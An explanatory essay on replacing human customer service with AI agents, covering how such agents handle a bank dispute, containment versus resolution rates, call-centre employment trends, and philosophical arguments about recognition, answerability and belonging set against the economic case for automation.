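# Replacing human service with AI: dignity, efficiency and social isolation

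## What is being automated, and how an automated contact works

Replacing human service with AI means using software instead of employees to deal with the public. Shops, banks, airlines, clinics and public offices are doing this with chatbots on their websites, voice systems on their phone lines and machines at their counters. Critics say the change deprives people of dignity and everyday human contact, and often saves less money than promised. Defenders say it gives more people faster, cheaper and less judgemental service.

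Both sides argue about the service encounter, meaning any exchange in which someone gets help, goods or a decision from an organisation's front line. Examples include buying a stamp, phoning an airline about a lost bag and applying for a housing benefit at a town hall. An employee who handles such an encounter finds out who the customer is and what they want, applies the organisation's rules, carries out the result (handing over goods, changing a record, refusing) and explains it. Machines have taken over these tasks at different times, and some tasks have passed to the customer instead.

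### From the shop counter to the AI agent

Until the early twentieth century, most grocers kept their stock behind a counter, and a clerk fetched each item. In 1916 Clarence Saunders opened the first Piggly Wiggly store in Memphis, Tennessee, where customers took goods from open shelves and carried them to a cashier. This shifted the work of fetching to customers without automating it. Self-checkout tills later shifted the cashier's scanning and bagging to customers too. The cash machine came closer to automation. Barclays installed one at its Enfield branch in north London in 1967, and it checked a voucher and a personal code and paid out banknotes without a teller.

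Phone menus spread in the 1980s. A recording reads out options, the caller presses a key, and the system either gives a fixed piece of information, such as an account balance, or sends the call to the right department. Anyone whose problem is not on the menu waits for a person.

Chatbots added typed conversation. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum developed the first documented one, ELIZA, at MIT in 1966; it matched patterns in the user's sentences and returned scripted replies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609* (2026), an analysis of a bill on customer service, describes three main types in use today. Menu-based bots take the customer through a decision tree of buttons, much like a phone menu. Rule-based bots look for keywords in what the customer types and pick an answer from a prepared list. Generative bots use a language model, a program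 trained on very large amounts of text, to compose a new reply each time. They can handle wording that no programmer anticipated, but they can also give false answers that sound confident.

Any of these may only talk. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that converses by text or voice and can also act, for example by issuing a refund. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), a paper on customer-service operations, treats the agent's output as a conversation plus a series of actions that change the company's records. These actions distinguish an agent from a chatbot that explains the refund policy and leaves the customer to find the form.

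Companies use the same AI technology either to replace workers who deal with customers (substitution) or to advise them (assistance). *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next* (Guanzon, 2026) describes assistance at call centres in Davao City in the Philippines, where staff use AI to answer faster, correct their grammar and get through heavy workloads. The best-known study of assistance, led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, covered more than 5,000 support workers. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026) reports that workers in the study resolved 15% more issues per hour with AI, and that less experienced workers gained most. *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the increase as 14%.

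The same software can provide assistance or substitution, depending on how a company deploys it. L.E.K.'s *Why Call Centers Will Not Disappear as Soon as You Think* reports that IBM's Watson Virtual Agent, launched in 2016, began as an aid to operators and could in theory replace them once it had processed enough of their data.

### One disputed charge, step by step

When a customer finds an unfamiliar $84 charge on a credit card statement and contacts the bank, an AI agent may now handle the problem. PYMNTS's *BMO Turns to Agentic AI to Resolve Card Issues* (2026) reports that the Canadian bank BMO uses one to help clients with credit card transaction problems. Banks do not usually publish the instructions these agents follow, but *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) provides them for a simulated bank called Rho-Bank. The simulation has accounts, a rulebook and customers played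 by a second language model, and it tests AI agents on 97 support tasks. Rho-Bank's rules make it possible to follow the $84 charge through each stage.

The agent first has to verify the customer's identity. At Rho-Bank, the customer must correctly give two of four details: date of birth, email address, phone number and postal address. A full name or a user number is not enough. The agent may not reveal anything about the account until it has logged the check. Customers can ask general questions without identifying themselves, but not file a dispute.

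Next it works out the request, which may not be the one the customer opens with. "I don't recognise this" could mean that a thief has the card number, that a forgotten subscription has renewed, or that a familiar shop bills under a company name the customer has never seen. In a sample conversation from Shi and colleagues, a customer who has lost a wallet asks for a freeze on two debit cards. The agent sees a credit card on the accounts as well and asks whether that was in the wallet too. The customer says it was, and by the end of the conversation the agent has cancelled both debit cards and ordered a new credit card.

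The third job is finding the policy. Rho-Bank's knowledge base holds 698 documents, and the average task requires information from about 19 of them. The agent starts with 14 tools, which are operations it can run on the bank's systems. Another 51 are described only in the documents, so an agent that misses the right page cannot carry out the operation. The agent must also reconcile rules from different pages. For example, Rho-Bank will not close a credit card account while a dispute is pending or a replacement card is in the post. If a customer says "take off this charge and close my account", the agent must explain that the account can't be closed until the dispute is resolved.

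The agent cannot edit the bank's database directly, so it then sends a command through a tool and reads the result. If the command fails or the agent never sends it, the dispute is not filed, even if the agent tells the customer it is. Some procedures require the agent to check that a change was made. For example, after Rho-Bank approves a dispute over reward points, the agent must recalculate the correct number from the card type, purchase category and any promotion, ignoring the expected figure in the dispute record, and then confirm that the new number appears in the transaction history.

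Finally, the contact closes or is escalated, meaning that the machine passes it to a person. Rho-Bank's agent may offer escalation only when it is sure that nothing in its instructions lets it solve the problem. If a customer asks for a person to help with a problem the agent can handle, the agent must say that it can help and try to do so. It may transfer the call only after the fourth request, unless a more specific rule applies.

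When Shi and colleagues published their test, the best system completed about 25.5% of the tasks. Giving the models the necessary documents in advance raised the best result only to 39.7%, so much of the difficulty lay in reasoning about the rules rather than finding them. Scores have since doubled. At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led the independent tester Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%. Victor Barres, one of the test's designers, reported in May 2026 that voice agents had closed most of the gap to the simpler text models in about eight months.

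These percentages are not the failure rates of real help lines. The designers steered conversations toward awkward cases, such as a customer who finds a "lost" card in a jacket pocket after the agent has frozen it. Many real requests are simpler. Faults in a test can also lower scores. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of an earlier test in the same family, points out that the earlier test still contained tasks with no possible solution.

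### Containment and resolution

Companies commonly judge an automated line by its containment rate, the share of contacts that end without the customer reaching a person, whether or not the problem was solved. The resolution rate is the share in which the problem was solved. The two rates can differ widely. Suppose 100 customers contact a bank about charges like the $84 one, and the contacts end as follows (invented numbers).

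| How the contact ends | Contacts | Contained | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI agent files the dispute correctly or explains the charge | 40 | yes | yes |
| The agent gives a wrong or useless answer, or the customer hangs up | 35 | yes | no |
| A person takes over and solves the problem | 20 | no | yes |
| A person takes over and does not solve it | 5 | no | no |

Containment is 75% and resolution is 60%. If the bank loosened its transfer rule so that 30 of the 35 customers in the second row reached an employee who solved their problem, containment would fall to 45% and resolution would rise to 90%. Under the stricter rule at Rho-Bank, a customer who asks three times for a person and then gives up counts as contained.

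Containment is also much easier to measure. As soon as a call ends, the phone system has a record of whether an employee joined it. To learn whether the charge has gone, the bank has to check the account later or see whether the customer contacts it again. If the customer does, the agent may contain that second contact too.

Researchers running a simulation know the correct outcome of each conversation in advance. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the simulated bank, passes a conversation only if the agent reached the right outcome and told the customer every required fact. A conversation cut off early scores zero. Each company still has to decide for itself whether a correct refusal counts as a resolution. The tests count it as a success because the agent followed the rules, but a customer whose dispute the bank has rightly turned down may not think the problem solved. Two companies can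 therefore report different resolution rates for identical service.

### The present scale

There are few reliable counts of companies using AI agents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites an estimate that 80% of companies were using chatbots for customer service in 2025 or planning to. The estimate comes from the blog of ChatMaxima, a chatbot company, and covers all chatbots, including those that cannot carry out tasks.

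*Customers Are 3x More Likely to Use Third-Party GenAI Than Company-Provided Chatbots* (2026), from the research and advisory firm Gartner, includes a survey of 1,303 senior leaders. Heads of customer service had put a median of 12% of their 2025 budget into AI, the highest share among the ten business functions compared. Gartner analyst Eric Keller says many company chatbots still mainly answer questions, although customers increasingly expect to book an appointment, submit a document or update an account. Researchers test agents on more ambitious tasks, such as changing flights, altering retail orders, fixing a phone connection and the bank tasks above.

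Few service departments had cut staff because of AI by late 2025. Gartner's *Only 20% of Customer Service Leaders Report AI-Driven Headcount Reduction* (2025) describes a survey of 321 leaders, of whom 20% had made such cuts and 55% had kept staffing stable while handling more customers. Departments tend to shrink by not replacing people who leave. Outsource Accelerator, a trade publication, reports that half of the service leaders in one survey had paused hiring or planned to within 18 months. A hiring pause is enough to shrink the workforce because turnover is high. Contact Center Pipeline (2026) estimates that 30% to 45% of American contact-centre workers leave each year. The same magazine, citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that the number of customer service representatives in the United States fell from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 in the spring of 2026, a drop of just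 under 4%.

The widest count of call-centre jobs is *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs in October 2026. Global call-centre headcount was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight, and the most recent fall was the steepest. The decline started in high-income countries and coincided with the arrival of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs had moved in step with other office work until the launch of ChatGPT, then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing. This pattern is consistent with an effect of AI, but the timing alone cannot rule out other causes. Of the call-centre workers in middle-income countries who move on, 10.8% reach better-paid fields such as technical support or software,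 and half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

Contact centre employment has so far kept growing in the Philippines, one of the main destinations for outsourced calls. Using figures from industry associations, the economist J.C. Punongbayan reports in The Straits Times that the country's contact centres added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025 and reached 1.68 million. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) finds that export revenue is still rising while job growth slows, and the industry has lowered its best-case employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to 2.14 million across all outsourced business services. Employment can grow in one country while it declines worldwide, since companies can send more of a shrinking workload to cheaper places. Punongbayan adds that hiring might have been stronger without automation, and that industry totals cannot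 isolate the effect of AI.

Customers are also using AI of their own. Gartner surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026 and found that they were about three times as likely to use another company's general AI tool as the firm's own chatbot to sort out a service problem. Use of the general tools had nearly doubled in a year, while use of company chatbots had not measurably changed since 2022. Among customers who use generative AI, 58% had used it to complete a task for them. AI can now make the phone call too. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) describes a service that calls businesses for paying subscribers, negotiates bills and books appointments, with the subscriber legally responsible for the call. If an AI agent answers, no person takes part in the conversation. For now, some banks limit what customers' agents can do. PYMNTS's *Big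 Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that in a single week in October 2026, several of the largest American banks decided that a customer's outside AI agent may look at the accounts but may not move money on its own.

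## The case for human service: dignity, answerability and belonging

Many critics would object to replacing an employee with an AI agent even if it resolved every contact correctly and at once. They give three main reasons. A person's attention affirms the customer's standing in a way that software cannot (recognition). Anyone who refuses a person a benefit or a refund should be able to hear that person's reasons and answer for the refusal (answerability). Small exchanges at tills and counters help strangers to trust one another (belonging). These arguments come from different fields and do not apply equally to a care worker's visit, a refusal of unemployment benefit and a parking payment.

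### Recognition

The sociologist Allison Pugh has developed the recognition argument most fully, in *The Last Human Job* (2024). Over five years Pugh interviewed more than 100 people, including therapists, doctors, teachers, chaplains and hairdressers, and spent hundreds of hours watching people work. Pugh calls what these jobs have in common connective labour, the work of seeing another person and having them feel seen. Fetterolf's interview with Pugh, *The Unique Magic That Happens When Two People Come Together*, lists its parts as listening with empathy, managing one's own emotions, and witnessing, which means reflecting back to the other person what one has understood about them. People rarely pay for this directly. In UVA Today's *Is Automation Making Your Life Worse?*, Pugh gives the example of a patient learning to manage diabetes, who pays for the knowledge but acquires it through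 the relationship with the doctor.

In *An Inequality Of Being Seen*, Pugh describes a nurse practitioner at a Philadelphia homeless shelter who dressed the wounds on a man's feet. The treatment could do little, because he would soon be walking on them all day again. But the nurse suspected that few people ever looked him in the eye, and remembered the moment as powerful for both of them. Pugh concludes that attention from another human gives people a dignity that being monitored and counted does not. On this view, a company can collect years of data on a customer without anyone ever paying attention to them.

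In a 1977 article, the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished appraisal respect, the esteem people earn by doing something well, from recognition respect, which they are owed simply because they are persons. Axel Honneth's *The Struggle for Recognition* traces people's sense of their own worth to the love of those close to them, equal legal rights, and their community's esteem for what they contribute. If Honneth is right, contempt damages the way people see themselves as well as offending them.

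The argument against replacement starts from the claim that a person's sense of their own worth depends partly on other people acknowledging it. An acknowledgement counts only when it comes from someone who could have withheld it, such as a clerk who could have ignored the customer. Software can't give or withhold regard, so a company that replaces the clerk with it takes an acknowledgement away, even if the customer gets the same stamp at the same price. In Human Centered's podcast interview *The Humanity of Connective Labor*, Pugh explains why the clerk's freedom matters, saying that a human gaze has its power because the person behind it might judge you.

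The premise about software is open to dispute, because people can feel that a machine has seen them. Pugh accepts this and mentions a podcast host who said they felt seen after asking ChatGPT about perfectionism. If recognition were only a feeling, a good enough chatbot could supply it.

The philosopher Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, replies that it is more than a feeling, and uses an invented nursing home to show why. The home is a windowless building between two factories, and nobody but the residents has been inside for five years. Beds turn the residents, wheelchairs steer themselves to the dining hall, and a machine like a cross between an octopus and a car wash bathes people. Medical staff in an Indian call centre diagnose illnesses through a robot, and relatives visit through another. The residents chat and laugh with robot companions, and may be happier than they would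 be in a real home with stressed, curt staff.

Sparrow calls this a dystopia. Happiness cannot be the measure of a good life, since a permanent morphine drip would then count as excellent care. Certain relationships are also part of a good life, even if the person does not notice that they are missing. One is recognition, in which a community acknowledges someone as a particular and valued member. Another is respect, in which other people give that person's aims the same weight as their own. Being treated politely by officials is a form of recognition, and having a vote on decisions that affect you is a form of respect. Sparrow argues that machines can provide neither, because they have no inner life and do not share human vulnerability. Readers who think that only experiences can make a life better or worse will see nothing wrong with the imaginary home, and facts about robots cannot settle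 this disagreement.

The recognition argument is strongest in care, because a frail person may see few people other than paid staff. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, found that almost all the jobs roboticists had proposed for machines in aged care (fetching and lifting, cleaning, monitoring and companionship) involve social contact. Someone who lives alone may look forward to talking with the cleaner, so even a robot vacuum cleaner can deprive its owner of a conversation. Sparrow and Sparrow expect financial pressure to lead providers to cut staff hours, rather than give staff more time to talk as engineers often promise. They also consider it unethical to offer robot imitations in place of real company, and propose that older people themselves deliberate about whether they want such machines.

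A care provider could prove the economic forecast about staff hours wrong by buying the vacuum cleaner and keeping the cleaner's visits, though the objection to imitation company would remain. Some residents will say they prefer the robot, and Sparrow accepts there is a case for letting them choose it. But people tend to lower their hopes to match their circumstances, so a preference for a robot over a rushed and irritable carer may mostly reflect how bad the human care is.

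Pugh told Human Centered that the longing to be seen belongs largely to the modern West, which limits how widely the argument applies. Anthropologists have described cultures in which people would rather not be easy to read. Even in the West, a driver feeding a parking meter wants a ticket, not acknowledgement. A nod from an attendant is pleasant, but it is hard to argue that the driver's dignity suffers without it.

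### Scripts, smiles and the objection that people already serve like machines

Many service jobs leave little room for recognition. The sociologist George Ritzer explained why in *The McDonaldization of Society* (1993), which argues that four principles of the fast-food restaurant have spread through the rest of life. Efficiency means finding the quickest way to complete a task, such as feeding a customer or closing a complaint. Calculability means counting things, such as calls per hour, and treating the count as a sign of quality. Predictability means that the burger and the greeting are the same everywhere. Control means limiting what workers and customers can do, often by having technology take over their decisions. A call centre applies all four when it times its calls, issues a script and uses software to decide which worker takes each call. On this view, replacing workers with a chatbot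 completes a change that employers began long before they could automate conversations.

In a 2006 review, the psychologist Nick Haslam distinguished two ways of denying people their humanity. In animalistic dehumanisation, people regard others as coarse, irrational or lacking self-control. In mechanistic dehumanisation, they regard others as cold, passive and interchangeable, like objects. The mechanistic kind can arise from indifference, without hatred. A clerk can do it to a claimant by treating them as a case number, and a customer can do it to a call-centre worker by treating them as an obstacle to a refund. Psychologists have run experiments on whether dealing with machines makes mechanistic dehumanisation more common.

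A scripted conversation between two people may be mechanistic on both sides, so the customer may lose nothing if a bot replaces the worker.

Arlie Hochschild's *The Managed Heart* (1983) raises a further difficulty with human service, its effect on the workers who provide it. Hochschild studied flight attendants, whose airline trained them to be warm, and bill collectors, whose employers wanted them to be harsh. Both did emotional labour, managing their feelings and how they showed them as part of a paid job. Some put on the required expression without the feeling, which Hochschild calls surface acting. Others worked on themselves until they felt it, which she calls deep acting. Over time, either can leave workers strained or unsure which feelings are their own.

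This matters to the recognition argument because the warmth that customers enjoy burdens the person providing it, and a fair account has to include that burden. Also, if an acknowledgement counts only when the giver could have withheld it, a smile that a supervisor enforces hardly counts.

Pugh responds by blaming how the work is organised. Pugh told Fetterolf that people mostly wound others when they are well-intentioned but in bad settings, so the remedy is to repair the settings. Doctors, for example, complained that entering data into electronic health records took their attention away from patients. According to The Hedgehog Review's *Only Connect*, the conditions Pugh thinks such work needs include money, time, space and a manageable number of clients for each worker. Pugh also thinks bad conditions lead to automation. In Eisenberg's *Allison Pugh on the Bonds That Sustain Us*, Pugh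 remarks that nobody proposes automating a good relationship with a therapist. But when managers script the work, the connection gets worse, and replacing it then seems no great loss.

That is a plausible history of many call centres, but it makes the argument a case for well-staffed human service. It does not show that an overworked employee reading from a script is better than a bot. When engineers tell Pugh that a bot is better than nothing, Pugh replies that poor people have nothing because governments underfund clinics and classrooms. A clinic manager with a fixed budget and a waiting list cannot act on that reply this year, although a legislature could.

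A better reason to think that even a flawed human encounter has something a machine's lacks is that people can notice they have misjudged someone and put it right. A therapist at the US Department of Veterans Affairs told Pugh about a patient who, after the therapist made a misjudged remark, said she would be too busy to come for a while. The therapist rang her, admitted to having got something wrong and asked for a correction. The patient returned, made great progress and later said the apology was the turning point, because she was used to large institutions and the therapist wanted to understand her. A chatbot can also apologise and ask what it got wrong, but on Pugh's account this apology worked because the therapist had chosen to care about the mistake.

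Sparrow also points out that human carers often fail to give recognition or respect, but that people widely see this as a moral failing. A relative can be angry with a rude nurse, and the nurse can be ashamed, because rudeness violates a standard that the nurse accepts, or ought to accept. People cannot hold a robot to such a standard, though they can hold its manufacturer to one.

Connective labour is not always kind, either. According to Inside Story, Pugh describes salespeople using it to persuade, and prison guards and detectives using it to control. The attention of a well-meaning professional can hurt too. One doctor told Pugh about a boy and his mother whose trust had taken years to win. When the mother asked for help with the boy's obesity, the doctor told him to drink fewer sodas. The boy cried, and the doctor never saw him again. Pugh regards this kind of shame as the strongest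 argument for machines, because people confess more readily to a computer. But Pugh adds that people may still be judged on what they disclose, for instance when an insurer uses that information to set a premium.

### Answerability

Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the ELIZA chatbot, became one of the first critics of handing human roles to computers. He was alarmed that people confided in the program even when they knew how simple it was. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement and comes from living a human life. He thought a computer should not do the job of a judge or a psychiatrist even if it could reach the same decisions. He also feared large programs that nobody fully understands, because their owners could blame the system for whatever it did.

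An argument for human decisions in service follows from these concerns:

1. A refusal or penalty that seriously affects someone needs a justification that the person can question.
2. Questioning it is worthwhile only if somebody can understand the person's reasons, change the outcome, and take the blame for a wrong one.
3. A machine cannot take the blame, and it may be unable to respond to reasons that its designers did not foresee.
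4. So a human with the power to change the outcome must stand behind every serious refusal.

The data scientist Cathy O'Neil tells a story that shows why people find this persuasive. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she was denied federal housing assistance. The error came to light only when one conscientious official looked into the result.

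The philosopher Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, argues that how a decision is made can matter even when a machine gets the answer right. A cancer patient mainly wants the most accurate diagnosis and may not care whether it comes from software or a doctor. But even if a robot judge were less biased and more consistent than a human one, its sentence would lack the value of coming from a fellow citizen who is bound by the same law as the defendant and can be held to account. Tasioulas adds that some decisions have no single best answer. Bail, for instance, involves the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on the accused's dependants as well as the risk of flight. He argues that choosing among reasonable options is part of what people value in self-government.

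Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), applies Darwall's concept of recognition respect to decisions such as an insurer's denial of life-saving treatment. Susienka argues that a person should make and communicate such a decision, aware of what it means for the patient's life. A correct answer from an AI is not enough, because nobody has taken on the decision as their own. An employee who merely passes on the output has not done so either. Susienka also worries that officials who no longer have to face a rule's consequences in individual cases will lose the habit of asking whether the rule is just.

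The most thorough opponent is the legal scholar Aziz Huq, whose *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) considers the possible justifications for such a right and finds that none supports it in general. Huq argues that a program will often make fewer mistakes than a person where either could do the job. Huq also denies that a human is always more respectful. In a welfare office or a criminal court, a powerful stranger may inspect your failings in public, rank you in a few minutes and take a dislike to you, so an impersonal machine may be easier on your self-respect. Many defendants already find the courts as baffling as any algorithm. The wish for a human may also be a habit that today's children may grow up without.

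Huq takes the Catherine Taylor case seriously, since only Taylor had the information that would have corrected the record. But if everyone can appeal to a person, Huq argues, reviewers will introduce errors as well as correct them. After the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply and almost doubled in some jurisdictions. Probation officers who overrode risk scores made predictions less accurate. Allowing appeals only against refusals would not solve the problem, because people with money and education are more likely to appeal, and some whose claims were rightly refused will win. In a welfare system with a limited budget, paying them leaves less for people in need. Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that meets standards of due process, privacy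 and equality.

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese agrees in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, and suggests that people who wait years for an official's ruling may one day demand a right to have a machine decide instead.

Huq's evidence is weaker for service than for sentencing. The studies of overrides mostly concern forecasts, which statistical tools are good at, such as whether an offender will commit another crime. A benefits claimant usually disputes something that has already happened, such as whether a letter arrived or whether two people with the same name have been confused. An official can often settle that with a document. Huq acknowledges that flawed records strengthen the case for review, because state agencies may have financial reasons to leave them uncorrected. A footnote also admits that Huq has no complete answer to the claim that a state's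 moral authority depends on citizens taking part in its decisions, though Huq does not find it compelling.

Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. They reject the common argument that human judgement is so poor that machines must improve on it, because it oversimplifies how both humans and machines decide.

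Putting a person at the end of an automated process may not satisfy anyone. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for software to draft rulings on contested unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents, with the aim of cutting the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee signs each ruling. A referee who disagrees with the draft must revise it, and the state's employment department then investigates the discrepancy. Signing the draft unchanged is plainly easier, and five minutes is little time to read a transcript closely. The article quotes a 2019 report in which the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls people in this position "moral crumple zones", the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who take the blame for a system they only partly control.

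*The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) concludes that Europe's existing right has failed on every count, including accuracy and dignity. Adam-Prassl wants to give people a say before, after and above the automated process, for example through better ways to contest its results, instead of relying on a single human inside it. *Aristotle and AI* (Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, 2024) proposes keeping a limited right that would bar AI from making some decisions and let people opt out of or appeal the rest.

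Much existing human service also fails the answerability test. A call-centre worker who can only read out a refusal cannot change it, whatever reasons the caller gives. For someone who has lost an unemployment benefit, an AI agent that quickly passes the case to an official who can reverse the decision is better than a helpful employee who cannot. An agent like the one at the simulated Rho-Bank, which usually transfers a customer only after a fourth request, is worse than either.

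Of the three cases, answerability applies most clearly to the benefits refusal. In home care, it applies more to a decision to cut someone's hours than to the daily visit. Paying for parking involves no refusal, so the argument doesn't apply until a fine arrives. A driver who could not pay because the machine was broken then needs somebody who can accept that explanation. Susienka's version of the argument covers only high-stakes decisions, so it would exclude a £60 fine or a refused refund on a pair of shoes.

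### Belonging

Ray Oldenburg's *The Great Good Place* (1989) introduced sociology to the idea of the third place, after home and work. Third places are the cafés, pubs, barbershops and corner shops where people come and go as they like, talk is the main activity, rank counts for little and regulars set the tone. Many are businesses, so the person behind the counter often introduces newcomers to the regulars.

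The psychologist Sherry Turkle, who has studied people's relationships with computers since the 1970s, argues in *Alone Together* (2011) that machines offer the comfort of company without its demands, and that people who get used to this come to expect less of one another. Pugh connects both ideas to commerce, telling UVA Today that people remain close to friends and family while more casual relationships in shops and civic life are fading. Pugh calls this a "depersonalization crisis".

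Strangers in a city mostly deal with one another because they have business to do. Jacobin's *Capital Is Degrading Connective Labor* (2025) gives the example of a barista whom a customer sees for ninety seconds a few mornings a week. The argument is that many such minor exchanges give people reason to expect decent behaviour from strangers, and each automated till removes a few. A shopper who uses one saves a minute and loses almost nothing. The damage appears only when most shoppers do the same, so the popularity of self-checkout does not show that a neighbourhood is better off with it. Pugh calls what is at risk "social intimacy", which encounters produce and the people in them share, so neither person would miss it on a single occasion.

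Some of these premises have more support than others. Pugh cites research for the claim that casual contacts improve wellbeing, and researchers have also measured their effects on loneliness. The claim that these contacts hold society together is Pugh's own argument. People can also come to trust strangers without staff between them. Coglianese notes that eBay offers buyers and sellers a fully automated way to settle disputes, and that customers who have used it are apparently more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. However, this shows trust in eBay's procedure, which is different from trust in one's neighbours.

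Encounters can also destroy trust. A customer whom shop staff regularly follow round the store may learn to distrust strangers. Pugh links the Black Lives Matter movement partly to Black people's experience of misrecognition by the police and other institutions. The belonging argument, like the recognition argument, therefore depends on staff treating people decently.

An ordinary checkout also has little in common with Oldenburg's café, because the cashier has to keep the queue moving and nobody lingers. National Catholic Reporter's *'The Last Human Job' probes our need for connection in professional spheres* describes the "chat checkout" at the Dutch supermarket chain Jumbo, a staffed lane where shoppers can talk with the cashier. Jumbo designed it to ease isolation, especially among older people. A shop with one such lane beside a row of self-service tills could offer more conversation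 than it did when every till had a cashier in a hurry.

Belonging also depends on meeting the same people again, which phone service seldom allows. A caller in Ohio who reaches a worker in Davao City will almost certainly never speak to that worker again, and they live in different communities. Replacing the worker with an AI agent may harm the caller in other ways and may leave the worker without a living, but it doesn't take away a neighbour. The argument from belonging is much stronger for a village post office, or for a care worker who has visited a client for three years and knows the grandchildren by name.

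Even in a car park, a commuter who greets the same attendant every morning has a weak tie, an acquaintance rather than a friend. The commuter loses that tie when an app takes over the payments, though a visitor who parks there once loses very little.

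## The case for automated service: freedom from queues, prices and judgement

The engineers who told Pugh that a bot is better than nothing assumed that people would often get nothing otherwise. Defenders of automation support that assumption on economic grounds. They also argue that a machine can be better than a person, because the customer does not have to please it or fear its contempt.

### Why personal service keeps getting dearer

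In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen asked why orchestras and theatres were always short of money. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes to perform a Beethoven piece as it did in Beethoven's time. But the players' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where output per worker has risen sharply, or fewer people will become musicians. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it affects any work in which the worker's time is most of what the customer receives.

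Suppose a town has a kettle factory and a council advice office, both paying £20 an hour. The figures here are invented and adjusted for inflation. Output per worker in the factory grows by 2% a year, so it doubles in 35 years, and wages across the town double with it. The office has to match those wages or its advisers will leave. Each adviser still sees four people an hour, because listening to someone's problem takes as long as before.

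| | Now | In 35 years |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | £20 | £40 |
| Kettles made per hour of work | 10 | 20 |
| Labour cost of one kettle | £2 | £2 |
| Visits handled per hour of work | 4 | 4 |
| Labour cost of one visit | £5 | £10 |
| Visits that £800 a day pays for | 160 | 80 |

The labour cost of a product or service is the hourly wage divided by output per hour, so it grows at roughly the rate of wages minus the rate of productivity. If wages grow by 2%, the labour cost of a kettle stays flat because productivity also grows by 2%, but the cost of a visit rises by the full 2%. Once that cost has doubled, an office that still has 160 visitors a day and a budget of £800 can serve only half of them. It can turn the others away, let the queue grow until enough people give up, or halve the length of each visit. The cost of answering routine questions with software isn't tied to wages in this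 way, so defenders say the fair comparison is between a machine and a queue.

*Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (2026), a study of people using an AI program called Ash for mental health support, reports that some valued it because it was available immediately when they had few alternatives. But in the interviews in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), people who used chatbots for company said they would have preferred another option.

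The kettle town also shows a weakness in the argument, because the townspeople can still afford all the advice they used to get. An hour's wage still buys four visits, and they have twice as many kettles as well. Visits become scarce only because the council's budget has not grown with wages, and they become harder to afford only for people whose incomes have lagged behind, such as a pensioner whose pension rises with prices rather than wages. The cost disease explains why managers are under pressure, but it does not follow that a rich society must choose between machines and queues.

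An adviser's output isn't completely fixed either. If AI assistance raises it by 15%, as it did for support workers in a study led by Brynjolfsson, the gain offsets about seven years of 2% annual wage growth. After that, costs rise again unless the assistance keeps improving.

### Impersonality as freedom

The German sociologist Georg Simmel made the classic argument that impersonal dealings set people free. In *The Philosophy of Money* (1900) he compared peasants who owed their lord labour, goods or money. A peasant who owes labour has to turn up and obey. One who owes honey or poultry has to keep bees or hens, but can decide how to spend the day. One who owes money can earn it in any way he chooses. As the debt becomes less personal, the lord has less control over the peasant's life.

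Simmel thought the same was true of buying and selling. A city dweller depends on far more people than a villager does, but hardly at all on any particular one, since another baker or tailor is always available. In "The Metropolis and Mental Life" (1903), he added that people in a small town watch one another closely, while the reserve of city people, which visitors find cold, lets them live as they like. But he also wrote that a person can feel loneliest in a city crowd.

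Villagers who bought on credit needed the grocer's goodwill. Fixed prices and self-service freed shoppers from much of this dependence, and defenders of AI agents see the technology as a further step. A widow who uses a chatbot to cancel her husband's phone contract does not have to keep her composure for a stranger, and a man with a stammer does not have to hurry because people are waiting behind him.

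The case for automated service conflicts directly with the recognition argument, because its defenders think customers are better off when no clerk can withhold respect from them.

However, the freedom Simmel describes depends on being able to go elsewhere. Someone claiming unemployment benefit has only one office to apply to. A machine there spares them a clerk's moods, but the office still decides the claim. Impersonal service isn't always private either. A stranger who sells a newspaper for cash soon forgets the buyer, whereas a chatbot can leave the company with a full transcript under the customer's name.

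### Shopping without an audience

Evidence that staff inhibit customers comes from Sweden, where only the state-owned Systembolaget may sell wine, spirits and strong beer in shops. Until 1989, all its customers ordered by naming a product to a clerk or pointing to it on a menu, and the clerk fetched it from a storeroom. Systembolaget then picked 14 fairly isolated towns with one shop each, grouped them into seven similar pairs, and between 1991 and 1995 converted one randomly chosen shop in each pair to self-service. Prices and products did not change.

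*The Effect of Social Interaction on Economic Transactions* (Goldfarb, McDevitt and colleagues, 2014) compared monthly sales in the two groups of shops. Self-service raised total sales by about 20%. Products with names so difficult that the menu printed a pronunciation guide also gained about 8% in market share, rising from roughly 20% of sales to just under 22%. Most French products had such a guide, and hardly any Swedish ones did.

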